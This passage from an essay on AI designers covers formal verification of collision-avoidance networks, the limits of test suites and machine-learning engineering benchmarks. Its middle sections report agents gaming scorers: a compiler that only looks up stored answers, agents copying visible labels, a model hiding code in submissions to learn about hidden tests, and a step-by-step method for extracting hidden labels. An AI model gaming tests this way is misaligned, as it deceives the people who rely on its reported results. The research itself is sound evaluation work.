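The table took up more than two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate it in less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: turn weakly left, strongly left, weakly right or strongly right, or do nothing. The system selects the advice with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible values of the previous advice and the nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same height.

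Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove facts about these networks for every input in a given range, which no number of test flights could do. Each network has 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once we know which units are passing numbers on, the network becomes a linear formula that a computer can check exactly. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Their program avoided checking most of them by considering a unit's two cases separately only when it had to. It could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods.

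They tested ten properties, though not all of them on every network. One property applies when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with both flying at roughly 1,000 feet a second. In that situation, the network must not give its best score to "do nothing". The program proved this for all 42 networks they tried it on. For other properties, it found inputs that broke the rule, or it ran out of time.

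At those speeds the two aircraft would meet within about a second, so a turn would hardly help if they were at the same height. The property is useful for detecting a badly trained network, but showing that aircraft will avoid each other also requires K. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, combined limits on the outputs of similar networks with limits on how aircraft can move. They could then prove some systems safe, but when they assumed that the aircraft could move more freely, unsafe encounters became possible with the same networks.

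Verification has become faster since these proofs. By 2025 the ACAS Xu networks were a routine exercise in an annual competition for verification programs, and the leading programs could settle most of the questions about them in seconds or minutes. They could also handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but for those they usually proved only that slight changes to a particular picture would not alter the answer. A hospital also wants to know that its scan reader will recognise disease. Proving this would require a formula that covers every picture of a diseased lung, which nobody has and faster verification doesn't supply.

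### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach from single networks to powerful AI in general, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI will satisfy the specification if the world model is right.

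The terms differ from Zave and Jackson's. The world model corresponds to K and the AI's behaviour to S, while the "specification" concerns effects in the world and so resembles R. A proof connecting all three would have exposed the Warsaw fault, but only if the world model had included hydroplaning.

The proposal can work with an imperfect world model. Engineers can prove that a bridge will stand in any wind up to a certain speed without predicting the weather. Similarly, a world model can allow for a range of possible events, and a verifier can put an upper bound on the probability of harm when certainty isn't possible. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank possible world models, specifications and verifiers by strength, so that developers can benefit from a partial version.

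Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that formal verification will work for the threats that matter most. He argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as the symbols match it. Proving that a new molecule will not harm people, for example, would require a far more detailed model of the human body than biologists can build, and measurements of particular bodies that nobody has. This is a strong objection to guarantees about open-ended activity in the world, but a weaker one for a drone or a power grid, where engineers already rely on mathematical models and know roughly where those models fail.

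Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk research, has tried to put the idea into practice. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed, started in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. Under the original plan, experts would work with AI to write models and specifications that people could inspect. Other AI systems would then propose solutions to practical problems, such as balancing an electricity grid, together with proofs that the solutions met the specifications. Grid balancing suits this method because grids obey known physical laws and their operators can measure most of what matters.

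Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help write world models, since people would take too long to write detailed ones unaided. An AI that can do this in many fields needs the broad understanding that the AI designer was supposed to do without.

### Who writes the assumptions

For most applications, a specification only moves the open part of the task to whoever writes K and R, but moving it can still be worthwhile.

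Specifying assumptions about the environment helps most when many designs can share them. One good model of how aircraft behave near one another can serve every drone that flies in the same airspace. The extreme case is basic technology, where almost everything outside the program is a computer. Jackson notes that for developers of an operating system's core, the environment is the rest of the machine and the programs that run on it. Other engineers have already described that environment exactly, and an AI that designs a faster sorting method or a more efficient training algorithm can rely on their descriptions. This is probably why Drexler's claim is most convincing for basic technology.

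Written assumptions are also easier to criticise than assumptions hidden in a design. An expert on tyres who read "the wheels send no pulses exactly when the aircraft is airborne" could object without understanding the code. The bank's staff could check K every week by investigating a random sample of payments and counting the frauds the detector missed. If the share of frauds it caught fell from 70 to 50 per cent, they would know the thieves had changed their methods and could withdraw the old specification.

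Still, somebody has to keep K up to date. Early makers of pendulum clocks found that their clocks ran fast in winter and slow in summer. As Jackson observes in his later essay, they couldn't realistically limit customers to using the clocks in one season, so they had to develop a pendulum that compensated for temperature. Specifications for banks and hospitals will need the same kind of revision much more often.

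This limits how much an economy can gain from a narrow designer. Suppose, for illustration, that it needs 10,000 specialised systems and that experts need six months of work to write R and K for each. That would take 5,000 person-years before the designer began, plus the time for revisions. That much work may be justified for safety where mistakes are very serious, as in aviation, but probably not for a small clinic that wants help with its appointments.

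People may also ask for whatever is easiest to specify. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report relays a worry that AI services will be better at objective aims, such as getting more clicks for a website, than at vague ones, such as giving its users something of real value. Similarly, a bank may know exactly how much it loses to fraud but have only a rough idea of how many customers it has annoyed. If its specification covers only fraud losses, the designer can satisfy it with a system that refuses far too many payments.

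Having an AI draft R and K for people to approve would save labour. The designer that receives the finished document could remain narrow, but the system that drafts it could not, and neither could a single system that did both jobs. Human approval gives some protection, particularly against plainly false assumptions. It is less reliable against missing ones, because reviewers must think of omissions such as the air conditioner themselves.

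## Whether a test suite can close the design task

Clients who can't write down everything they want may still recognise it when they see it. They could therefore give the AI designer a fixed set of tests and a scorer, and ask it only to raise the score. In the closed version of the fraud task, for example, the designer would try one detector after another until the total cost of the errors stopped falling.

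METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that automatic tests are reusable, run quickly and don't require anyone to inspect the results by hand. Developers can also use tests to specify something that nobody can define, since a radiologist who has no formula for a diseased lung can still label ten thousand scans.

The method works very well when a check covers every possible case. AlphaEvolve could rely on a score for matrix multiplication because a few lines of algebra show whether an algorithm is right for all numbers at once. Most test suites only sample the possible cases, however, so they may miss some failures.

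### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a system has an unknown chance p of failing in any one use, and it passes n independent tests without a failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they can't rule out is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

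Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

| Tests passed without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A detector that passed 3,000 tests without an error could therefore make 1,000 mistakes a day at a bank that handles a million payments a day. A chess program can play three million test games against itself, but hospital cases accumulate more slowly. The Michigan hospital that tested Epic's sepsis model had 2,552 stays with sepsis in just under a year, so it would need roughly a thousand years to collect three million.

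The bound also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the cases the system will meet, that the scorer marks each one correctly, and that the designer did not pick the system because it passed these particular tests. An AI designer that works by search breaks the last assumption. For example, it might produce 1,000 unrelated designs that each fail 0.2 per cent of the time, which is twice the bound for 3,000 tests. Each design has only about a 0.25 per cent chance of passing all 3,000, but the chance that at least one will pass them all is more than 90 per cent. If the designer submits a design that passed, the bank will wrongly conclude that it fails less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Testing that design on a new set of cases would correct the mistake.

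New tests don't help if conditions change afterwards. Suppose one payment in a thousand comes from a new phone app, so the 3,000 tests include three such payments. By the same formula, three clean results are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent on payments from the app. This hardly matters while the app is rare, but if a tenth of all payments come through it a year later, the detector could be failing on 6 per cent of the bank's payments, about sixty times the bound, without having changed. Another detector with the same test score might handle the app's payments well, because training can be underspecified.

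A thief is worse than an unlucky change because he looks for the failures that remain. If one in a thousand possible frauds would get past the detector, he has an even chance of finding one in about 700 random attempts. He can then repeat it, and the detector will miss it every time until somebody notices.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

The calculation assumes that the scorer marks each answer correctly. Audits in programming, where automatic tests are common and experts can check them, suggest that this assumption is often false.

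SWE-bench Verified was long a standard test of AI programmers. It has 500 real problems from open-source programs. The model gets a description of each problem and has to change the code to fix it, and the scorer then runs tests the model hasn't seen. The programs' developers wrote most of these tests alongside their original fixes. OpenAI prepared the set in 2024 from 1,699 problems, dropping those found unsuitable by three experts who had reviewed each problem independently.

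The set still had serious faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found 59.4 per cent of the problems badly flawed. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required a detail that a correct repair did not need. For example, the tests for one problem call a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In 18.8 per cent, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, one original repair fixed three faults in a mathematics program, and its tests checked all three, but the description given to the model covered only one.

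OpenAI chose problems that were hard for its model, so the proportion of flawed problems in the whole set is probably lower. But 59.4 per cent of those 138 problems is 82, so at least 16 per cent of the 500 are flawed. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI advised developers to use a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the advice in July 2026 after auditing that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Human engineers, five to each task, counted 249 broken tasks.

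Tests that check too little can let a bad design into use, because an incomplete repair passes them, whereas tests that are too strict only reject good designs. The engineers named checking too little as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1 per cent in their review. These figures are more believable because OpenAI, which has some interest in blaming tests that its models fail, has no such interest in pointing out tests that its models pass too easily.

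Even a sound test may leave out much of what people want. In METR (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. Maintainers decide which changes go into a program, and these four judged about half of the changes that had passed the tests not good enough to accept. Some were merely untidy, but others broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

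Maintainers are not perfectly consistent either. They approved only 68 per cent of the human-written changes METR gave them, all of which the projects had already accepted. The estimate of about a half allows for this. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. METR therefore claims only that test scores overstate how useful AI systems' work is, not that these systems are unable to satisfy maintainers.

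In an earlier and much smaller METR study, code that passed every test still needed work before it could be used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, passed the hidden tests in 38 per cent of its attempts at 18 programming tasks. METR's staff examined 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed every test, and found none usable as it stood. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix each one, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers had taken on average to do a whole task.

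The projects' developers knew these standards without having to put them into tests. Nurses and bank clerks probably have many more such standards, and a test suite for their work would have to include the ones that matter.

### When the designer works on the scorer

A gap in the tests does little harm if the designer is doing the job properly anyway. It matters much more if the designer's only aim is a higher score. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked coding agents, language models that can edit files and run programs, to write 30 large pieces of software. The agents could see tests that checked one feature at a time. Zhao and colleagues kept back other tests that used several features together, as a real user would, and measured the gap

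Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

One task was to write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a computer. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. The compiler it wrote only looked up answers in this table. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search procedure ranked the table-based version higher because it passed more of the visible tests.

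Such blatant cheating was rare. More often the features worked separately but not together. One kind of database program passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results "reward hacking", the usual term for raising a score without doing the intended task, but much of it looks like ordinary difficulty with large programs. The worst gaps were larger for longer programs, and stronger models tended to have smaller gaps.

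A second experiment is closer to an AI designer's work, because the agents were building machine learning models. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) first asked two agents to make yes-or-no predictions from census records. The agents had 600 records for training and 200 for measuring progress, and their files included the correct answers for both sets. A simulated user kept asking for a higher score on the 200. In all ten runs the score reached 100 per cent, while accuracy on a further 200 hidden records stayed near 81 per cent.

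They then tested 13 agents on 34 tasks with tables, text and images. In 403 of 1,326 runs, the agent exploited the visible answers, usually by copying them or by training the model on them. Agents that did better on the hidden data also tended to exploit the answers more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. This study and SpecBench measured different things, which may be why their results seem to conflict. A more capable agent is less likely to build a database whose parts don't fit together, but it may also be quicker to see that copying the answers will satisfy the user. The answers were visible in the files, so some agents may have treated them as fair to use.

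In June, exploitation nearly ruined a measurement by METR (2026). It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to find its time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one case it hid code in its trial submissions that would reveal information about the hidden tests. METR's estimate depended on how it treated such attempts:

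- If cheating counts as failure, the horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards those attempts, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

METR regards none of these figures as robust. All three come from the same attempts, and the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. People had to decide which solutions were legitimate before the score could show how good the model was. OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

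Capable agents may also think about the scorer without breaking any rule. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several ways coding agents exploit tests, including reasoning about hidden tests or grading when deciding on the final answer. OpenAI found a mild example in its February audit. GPT-5.2 remembered a new option from a program's later release notes and reasoned that hidden tests would check the new behaviour, although the problem description did not explicitly require the option.

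This undermines the reason for using tests to keep a designer narrow. The bank supplied a file and a scorer so that the designer would have to think only about payments and labels. A designer that thinks about the scorer may also consider how people choose test cases, where they keep the answers and what they are likely to overlook. That requires knowledge about people and institutions, and nobody can specify its scope in advance. The designer's objective also changes from building a good detector to getting a good score. A score therefore closes the design task only if the designer does not reason about the scorer.

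An exact checker meets this condition in practice. However much a designer knows about the algebra of a matrix method, it can pass only by finding a correct method, as long as it can't tamper with the checker. A simple search such as AutoML-Zero also meets the condition, because it has no representation of the scorer. But such a search can still find a flaw in the scorer by accident and keep whatever exploits it, so the tests have to be good too.

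The condition is harder to meet for the AI designer in the proposal, because testing specialised systems is part of its job. To test a fraud detector well, the designer has to understand how a detector can do well on old payments and badly on new ones. It could apply that understanding to the tests of its own work.

### Hidden tests, varied tests and human review

The simplest precaution is to tell the designer not to exploit the tests. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, an explicit prohibition reduced exploitation from 100 per cent of runs to 8.3 per cent. The designer still exploited the tests in some runs, and a client who relies on a prohibition has to trust the designer to obey it, so the score is no longer a substitute for trust.

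Hidden tests are more secure, and they exposed the false compiler at once. But they lose their value if the designer can use them repeatedly. Suppose the bank keeps the labels of 200 payments secret and reports the exact accuracy of every design. The designer first submits "honest" for all 200, then changes one answer at a time. Whenever the accuracy rises, that payment was a fraud. After 201 submissions, the designer knows every label but has learned nothing about how to detect fraud. The bank can avoid this by reporting the result only once, but then the designer can't use it to improve the design, and the bank needs new hidden tests if the design fails.

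Answers can also leak from elsewhere. In METR's 2025 study, several agents found the original human solution online, and METR had to exclude those runs. NIST, the American standards institute, reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers on the internet. Blocking a website that hosted many of the benchmarks reduced the models' performance by about 15 per cent. Hiding a test also does not improve its quality. The flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified were hidden from the models.

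More varied tests sometimes help. Zhao and colleagues gave the agents extra visible tests that combined features. On a database task, the gap between results on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 percentage points to 9. On the compiler task it rose by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed. Their explanation is that extra tests help an agent that is able to do the work but had no signal to do it, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it.

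A program can generate new test positions for a chess engine indefinitely, but the bank gets new tests for its fraud detector only as fast as customers make payments and investigators label them. The bank could invent tests in advance, but whoever invents them, like whoever simulates thieves, needs the knowledge that the tests were meant to replace.

People can catch faults that no test covers, as the maintainers did. OpenAI now favours having experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers judge the whole result, which it admits takes a lot of resources. Reviewers also disagree and miss things. Faults remained in SWE-bench Verified even though three experts had looked at every problem before OpenAI published it. AI reviewers can do some of the work. OpenAI's did much of it in the July audit, but they found fewer faults than the engineers did.

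The time a review takes also limits when people can do one. If a search produces 1,000 detectors and a proper review of each takes a day, nobody will review them all. The automatic score will guide the search, and people will review only the few top-scoring designs. Any designs that exploit the scorer are likely to be among these, and the bank's reviewers need to know how thieves and customers behave to recognise them.

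## What machine learning engineering benchmarks ask of an AI designer

The closest evidence of how good an AI designer would be at its job comes from machine learning engineering benchmarks. In these sets of tasks, an AI agent has to build, train or speed up AI systems, and a scorer marks the result. Each agent works through a harness, a program that lets a language model edit files, run commands and keep working for hours. Scores have risen fast since 2024. What they mean for premise 2 depends on how much the agent is told and how much it has to find out for itself.

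### Faster code and Kaggle competitions

Anthropic tests its models on a completely closed task, in which the model receives an AI training program and has to make it run faster. By Anthropic's own figures, its models achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. Evaluators can judge the result by timing the program and checking that it still does the same training, without considering users or institutions.

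Kaggle competitions leave more to the agent. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 past competitions into tests. One involves predicting how quickly an mRNA vaccine breaks down, and another involves deciphering ancient scrolls. The agent gets a description of the problem, the training data and a tool that checks whether a submission is valid but doesn't score it. It has 24 hours and one graphics processor (GPU), a chip used to train neural networks.

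The scorer compares the agent's predictions with the results of the people who entered the original Kaggle competition, and awards a medal if the agent would have placed high enough. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10 per cent if 1,000 or more teams entered, and in the top 40 per cent if fewer than 100 did. Only nine people have ever won medals in 75 Kaggle competitions. The comparison is rough, because people often had weeks or months to compete, while the agents can use methods invented since.

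The best agent in 2024 used OpenAI's o1-preview and won a medal in 16.9 per cent of the competitions, or 34.1 per cent with eight attempts at each. In March 2026 Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*, a third-party register of results, listed a medal rate of 77.8 per cent for Disarray, an agent that combines four language models. On the 22 easiest competitions, Disarray's rate was about 91 per cent.

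One rule directly relevant to premise 2 is that the agent must train a separate model to produce the predictions, and may not write them from its own knowledge of the world. A language model that knows a lot about vaccines can therefore use this knowledge to choose a design, but not to answer the questions.

To test whether GPT-4o was recalling published solutions, Chan and colleagues also rewrote all 75 competition descriptions, removing the competition's name and any text not essential to the task. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5 per cent of competitions with the original descriptions and 8.4 per cent with the new ones. The result also suggests that knowing where a problem came from gave the model little help. But the new descriptions kept the key information, and a model that wins so few medals may not be good enough to benefit from background information.

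### Finding the training data

In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the agent must obtain its own training data, whereas a Kaggle contestant is given it. Developers usually make a chatbot by training a "base model" to predict text, then training it further to be a useful assistant. The agent carries out this second stage, called post-training. It gets one of four small base models, a target test, ten hours on one H100 (a powerful GPU), internet access and a program that measures progress, but no starting code. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. Another language model checks for violations, and a run that breaks the rules receives the base model's score.

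There are seven target tests, which with four base models makes 28 tasks. The overall score is a weighted average, in which test i has a weight proportional to

wᵢ = 1 ÷ (official score − base score)

The official score is the score of the developer's own post-trained model. On a science test, official models averaged 36.2 per cent and base models 8.5 per cent, a difference of 27.7 points. On function calling, where a model must write an exact instruction to another program, the difference was 83.5 points. One point in science therefore counts about three times as much as one point in function calling.

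In March 2026 the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent. The base models scored 7.5 per cent and the official models 51.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six months earlier, had reached only 9.9. Some of the agents' gains were easy to achieve, because base models often fail by putting the answer in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues showed the base models a few examples, the models scored 18.1 per cent without any training.

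*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B:

| Target test | Agent with GPT-5.6 Sol | Agent with Claude Opus 4.8 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| Coding | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
| Science | 30.5 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| Medical conversation | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 15.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
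| Creative writing | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

The scores don't divide simply between subjects with exact answers and subjects without. The largest gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is in creative writing, where there is no answer key and a language model compares the texts. That result fits the worry that a designer needs to understand a subject to judge success in it. But a language model also marks the medical conversations, where both agents came close to the official model or beat it, and both were well behind in competition mathematics, which has an answer key.

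The official models have to be good at many things, while each agent trains a model for one test at a time. The comparison therefore overstates the agents' ability at general post-training, but it is the right one for the proposal, because an AI designer's whole job is to produce systems that do one thing. The agents also had far less computing power than official post-training, which takes thousands of GPU-hours. In ten hours, an agent using GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 per cent on function calling, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version.

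### Research problems and published papers

Other benchmarks take their tasks from AI research. RE-Bench, as Rank and colleagues describe it, sets open-ended research problems and has human results for comparison. AIRS-Bench takes 20 tasks from papers that held the best published result. According to *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), the agent receives training data, test inputs and 24 hours on an H200 GPU, but no starting code. The scoring uses a logarithm of the distance to a perfect score, so cutting the error from 10 per cent to 1 counts as much as cutting it from 100 to 10. *1GC-7RC* (2026) supplies a dataset and an evaluation protocol for each of seven tasks and leaves the architecture, training program and settings to the agent.

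In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce published AI research from scratch. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) explains that a rubric divides each paper into yes-or-no requirements with different weights, and a language model decides which ones the agent has met. If the only requirements were preparing the data, with a weight of 1, and implementing the training method, with a weight of 3, an agent that met just the second would score 75 per cent. A cheaper version of the benchmark checks the code without running it.

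A published paper is a kind of specification. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests the replication of published papers, thanks those papers' authors for clarifying their methods, sharing additional materials and checking each rubric. Even papers written by experts for other experts had left out details needed to define a successful replication.

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents work, using 36 tasks from the AutoLab collection. The tasks cover model development, system optimisation, puzzles and GPU programming in CUDA. Each has an objective, a working but deliberately slow or weak program to start from, a time limit of 2 to 12 hours and an automatic scorer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and compares the result with the starting program and an expert's solution. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, 0.74, among seven models tested in June and July 2026.

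Small differences between agents in such tables may mean little. On FML-Bench, which has 18 research tasks in ten fields, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found that the gaps between the leading agents were small relative to the variation between runs.

### Building the tools that build AI

*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the hardest of these benchmarks, has agents build whole systems. Its six tasks cover most of the technical work behind an AI agent. The agent being tested starts from a minimal program, works without internet access and has 4 to 12 hours on one to sixteen GB300 GPUs. The benchmark compares its result with a system built by human engineers, on the same hardware. In the table, a score of 1 means that the result equals the human-built system.

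| Task | Score of Claude Opus 5.5 | Agents, out of 11, that beat the human-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Train a language model from scratch | 1.11 | 4 |
| Prepare a model to gain the most from a fixed later round of training | 1.82 | 3 |
| Train a coding agent by trial and error | 0.99 | 0 |
| Write software that runs a very large model for its users | 1.41 | 2 |
| Write a harness for coding agents | 1.07 | 1 |
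| Share 16 GPUs among 28 models | 1.11 | 2 |
| Average | 1.25 | |

The other ten agents averaged 0.60, and six of the eleven scored zero at running the very large model. Much of Opus 5.5's lead over the human-built systems comes from the task in the second row, without which its average would be 1.14. Its advantage in writing a harness came from fixing one extra bug. The result is still impressive because the competing systems include widely used software that large communities of engineers have developed. But the human comparison is with these finished products, not with a person who had the same few hours to write one.

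Zhou and colleagues rate their own benchmark and older ones on freedom of design, realism, how much the agent must build on its own, and how much of AI development they cover. RE-Bench rates well on freedom and building but covers little of AI development. Only Zhou and colleagues' benchmark gets full marks on all four criteria, which is unsurprising because they chose the criteria. The criteria also leave out whether the agent has to find out what people want.

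The task of running the very large model replays recordings of real traffic from coding agents, 16 sessions at a time, in place of live users. It sets a fixed price for input and output text. The score is income per GPU-hour, so an agent can improve the service without knowing anything about the people who pay for it.

GPT-6.1 Sol's software earned $9.70 per GPU-hour, while the human-built system earned $8.18. But for the slowest tenth of requests, the first word of an answer took at least 24 seconds to arrive, compared with 12 seconds for the human-built system. The customers were recorded, so they couldn't complain about delays or move to a competitor. A company that cared about those delays would have to put a price on waiting, just as the bank had to put a price on a refused payment.

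### The steps that benchmark authors do themselves

Developing the bank's fraud detector took eight steps, from choosing the task to revising the system once it was in use. The benchmarks mainly test the technical steps in the middle.

| Benchmark | Who chose the problem? | Who gathered the data? | Who set the metric? | Who modelled the users? | Who watched the deployed system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
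| Anthropic's speed-up task | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No users | Nobody |
| MLE-bench | Competition hosts | Competition hosts | Competition hosts | Competition hosts, if anyone | Nobody |
| AIRS-Bench | Authors, from papers | Authors, from papers | Authors, from papers | Nobody | Nobody |
| PaperBench | The paper's authors | Mostly the paper's authors | Authors, with the paper's authors | Nobody | Nobody |
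| AutoLab | Authors | Authors, where a task needs data | Authors | Nobody | Nobody |
| PostTrainBench | Authors | The agent | Authors | Authors of the target tests | Nobody |
| Singularity-Bench | Authors | Authors, though the agent selects from it | Authors | Authors, through recorded traffic and prices | Nobody |

PostTrainBench is the only benchmark in the table that leaves the agent to gather the data. People chose the problem and the metric for every benchmark. Each run ends when the agent submits its work, so no agent had to monitor its system in use and repair it when users changed their habits.

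Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they selected competitions with clear problem statements, clean data and clear metrics, whereas in real AI research "figuring out the dataset and metrics is part of the problem". Toner and colleagues list designing benchmarks as one of a research scientist's tasks, and conclude that existing benchmarks are not enough to measure how far AI research has been automated.

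Benchmarks omit these parts of the work for practical reasons. A benchmark needs comparable results, which it can't get if each agent picks its own problem or measure of success. Watching a deployed system would take months and expose real people to bad designs. So these benchmarks will probably keep testing the closed part of the work, even as their tasks become harder.

Singularity-Bench hides some of its metrics. When preparing a model for later training, the agent has to choose from about 700 billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text, mathematics, code and chat without knowing which tests will decide its score. Opus 5.5 ran its own trials and noticed that its model answered coding problems in the wrong style, so it added examples in the right one. This is open design on a small scale, because the agent had to work out what would count as success. But it knew the general form of the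 answers, and it had everything it needed in the files and the computer.

### Where agents lose marks

Many failures in 2024 came from agents managing their tools, time and memory badly. Agents submitted invalid files despite having a tool to check them. Some stopped within minutes when they had 24 hours, and others ended their runs by starting programs that used up the computer's memory. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a second GPU, they found no attempt to use it in the logs they read. GPT-4o's results also depended heavily on the harness. It won medals in 0.8 and 4.4 per cent of the competitions with two general-purpose harnesses, and in 8.7 per cent with one built for Kaggle, which kept prompting it to improve its score until the time ran out.

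Newer agents still mismanage time. In one PostTrainBench run, Claude Opus 4.5 began training on about 203,000 examples without checking how long this would take. Nearly six hours later, the training program stopped at its time limit, 38 per cent complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, later raised it to 30,000, and finished with a model that solved 37 per cent of the coding problems. Many other agents gave up after two or three hours. On Singularity-Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol misread the clock in one run and stopped after 7.5 of its 12 hours.

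Li and colleagues tried to find out which part of the work causes the losses. They scored three things from 0 to 1 on the basis of the recorded runs:

- Framing: how quickly the agent's ideas lead to a strong solution.
- Execution: how reliably its changes produce a program that works.
- Feedback control: how well it keeps its gains and recovers when a change makes things worse.

All seven models scored high on execution (0.88 to 0.97), much lower on framing (0.47 to 0.61), and between 0.77 and 0.93 on feedback control. The weak point also depended on the task. In GPU programming, agents had trouble finding a good idea, with a framing score of 0.37. In model development, they nearly always produced working programs (0.99) but were worse at keeping the progress they had made (0.74). DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, ended its runs with about 80 per cent of the best score it had reached during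 them.

Agents are also weak at judging their own results. Several agents on Singularity-Bench trained a model to imitate chains of reasoning too long for it to finish within the permitted length, which made it worse. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a harness that checked whether work was finished, but the check accepted false claims of success from the model inside the harness. Opus 5.5 did better partly because it took measurements before designing, got a complete version running early, and decided in advance how it would choose between versions.

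Some errors come from not knowing enough about the data. The function-calling test in PostTrainBench has a public file labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on it without recognising this. (Other agents copied test questions knowingly, which is another example of exploiting the scorer.) To avoid this mistake, a designer has to know how the file was made, just as the bank has to know who labelled its payments. In another case, Opus 4.7 spent six rounds storing answers for reuse, a technique it had learned from an earlier task, although almost every input in the new task was different.

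Most of the reported failures therefore involve general planning or AI engineering itself. Two other findings are consistent with this. Li and colleagues had each model write down lessons from one finished task and use them on others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lessons were about checking constraints, verifying results and undoing bad changes. When it used them, the number of runs that scored zero fell from 13 out of 57 to none. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that improve results on PostTrainBench by giving the agent more structure. One of them, AutoTrainess, separates planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and record-keeping into stages.

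However, advice that sounds general may help more with some kinds of problem than others. Li and colleagues also let a model improve another model's harness by watching that model work on three tasks. The new harness included instructions to identify what the scorer rewards, try something bigger when progress stalls and protect the best result. It raised the average score by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on similar ones, but produced no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task.

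Delegating work also had mixed results. When Zhou and colleagues required GPT-6.1 Sol to use at least five helper agents, the income from its software fell from $9.70 to $2.09 per GPU-hour. It gave the helpers small repairs and no access to the GPUs, and it followed one helper's advice not to rebuild the software, although rebuilding was what had made its solo version good. Opus 5.5, working at a lower effort setting than in the main test, gave its kernel and benchmark helpers a GPU each, and its income rose from $7.31 to $10.32 per GPU-hour.

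Knowledge of banks or hospitals may still be important. The benchmarks can't reveal many failures caused by a lack of it, because the people who built them have already answered the questions where it would count. For example, an agent can't misjudge what a refused payment costs if it never has to decide that.

### What high scores mean for premise 2

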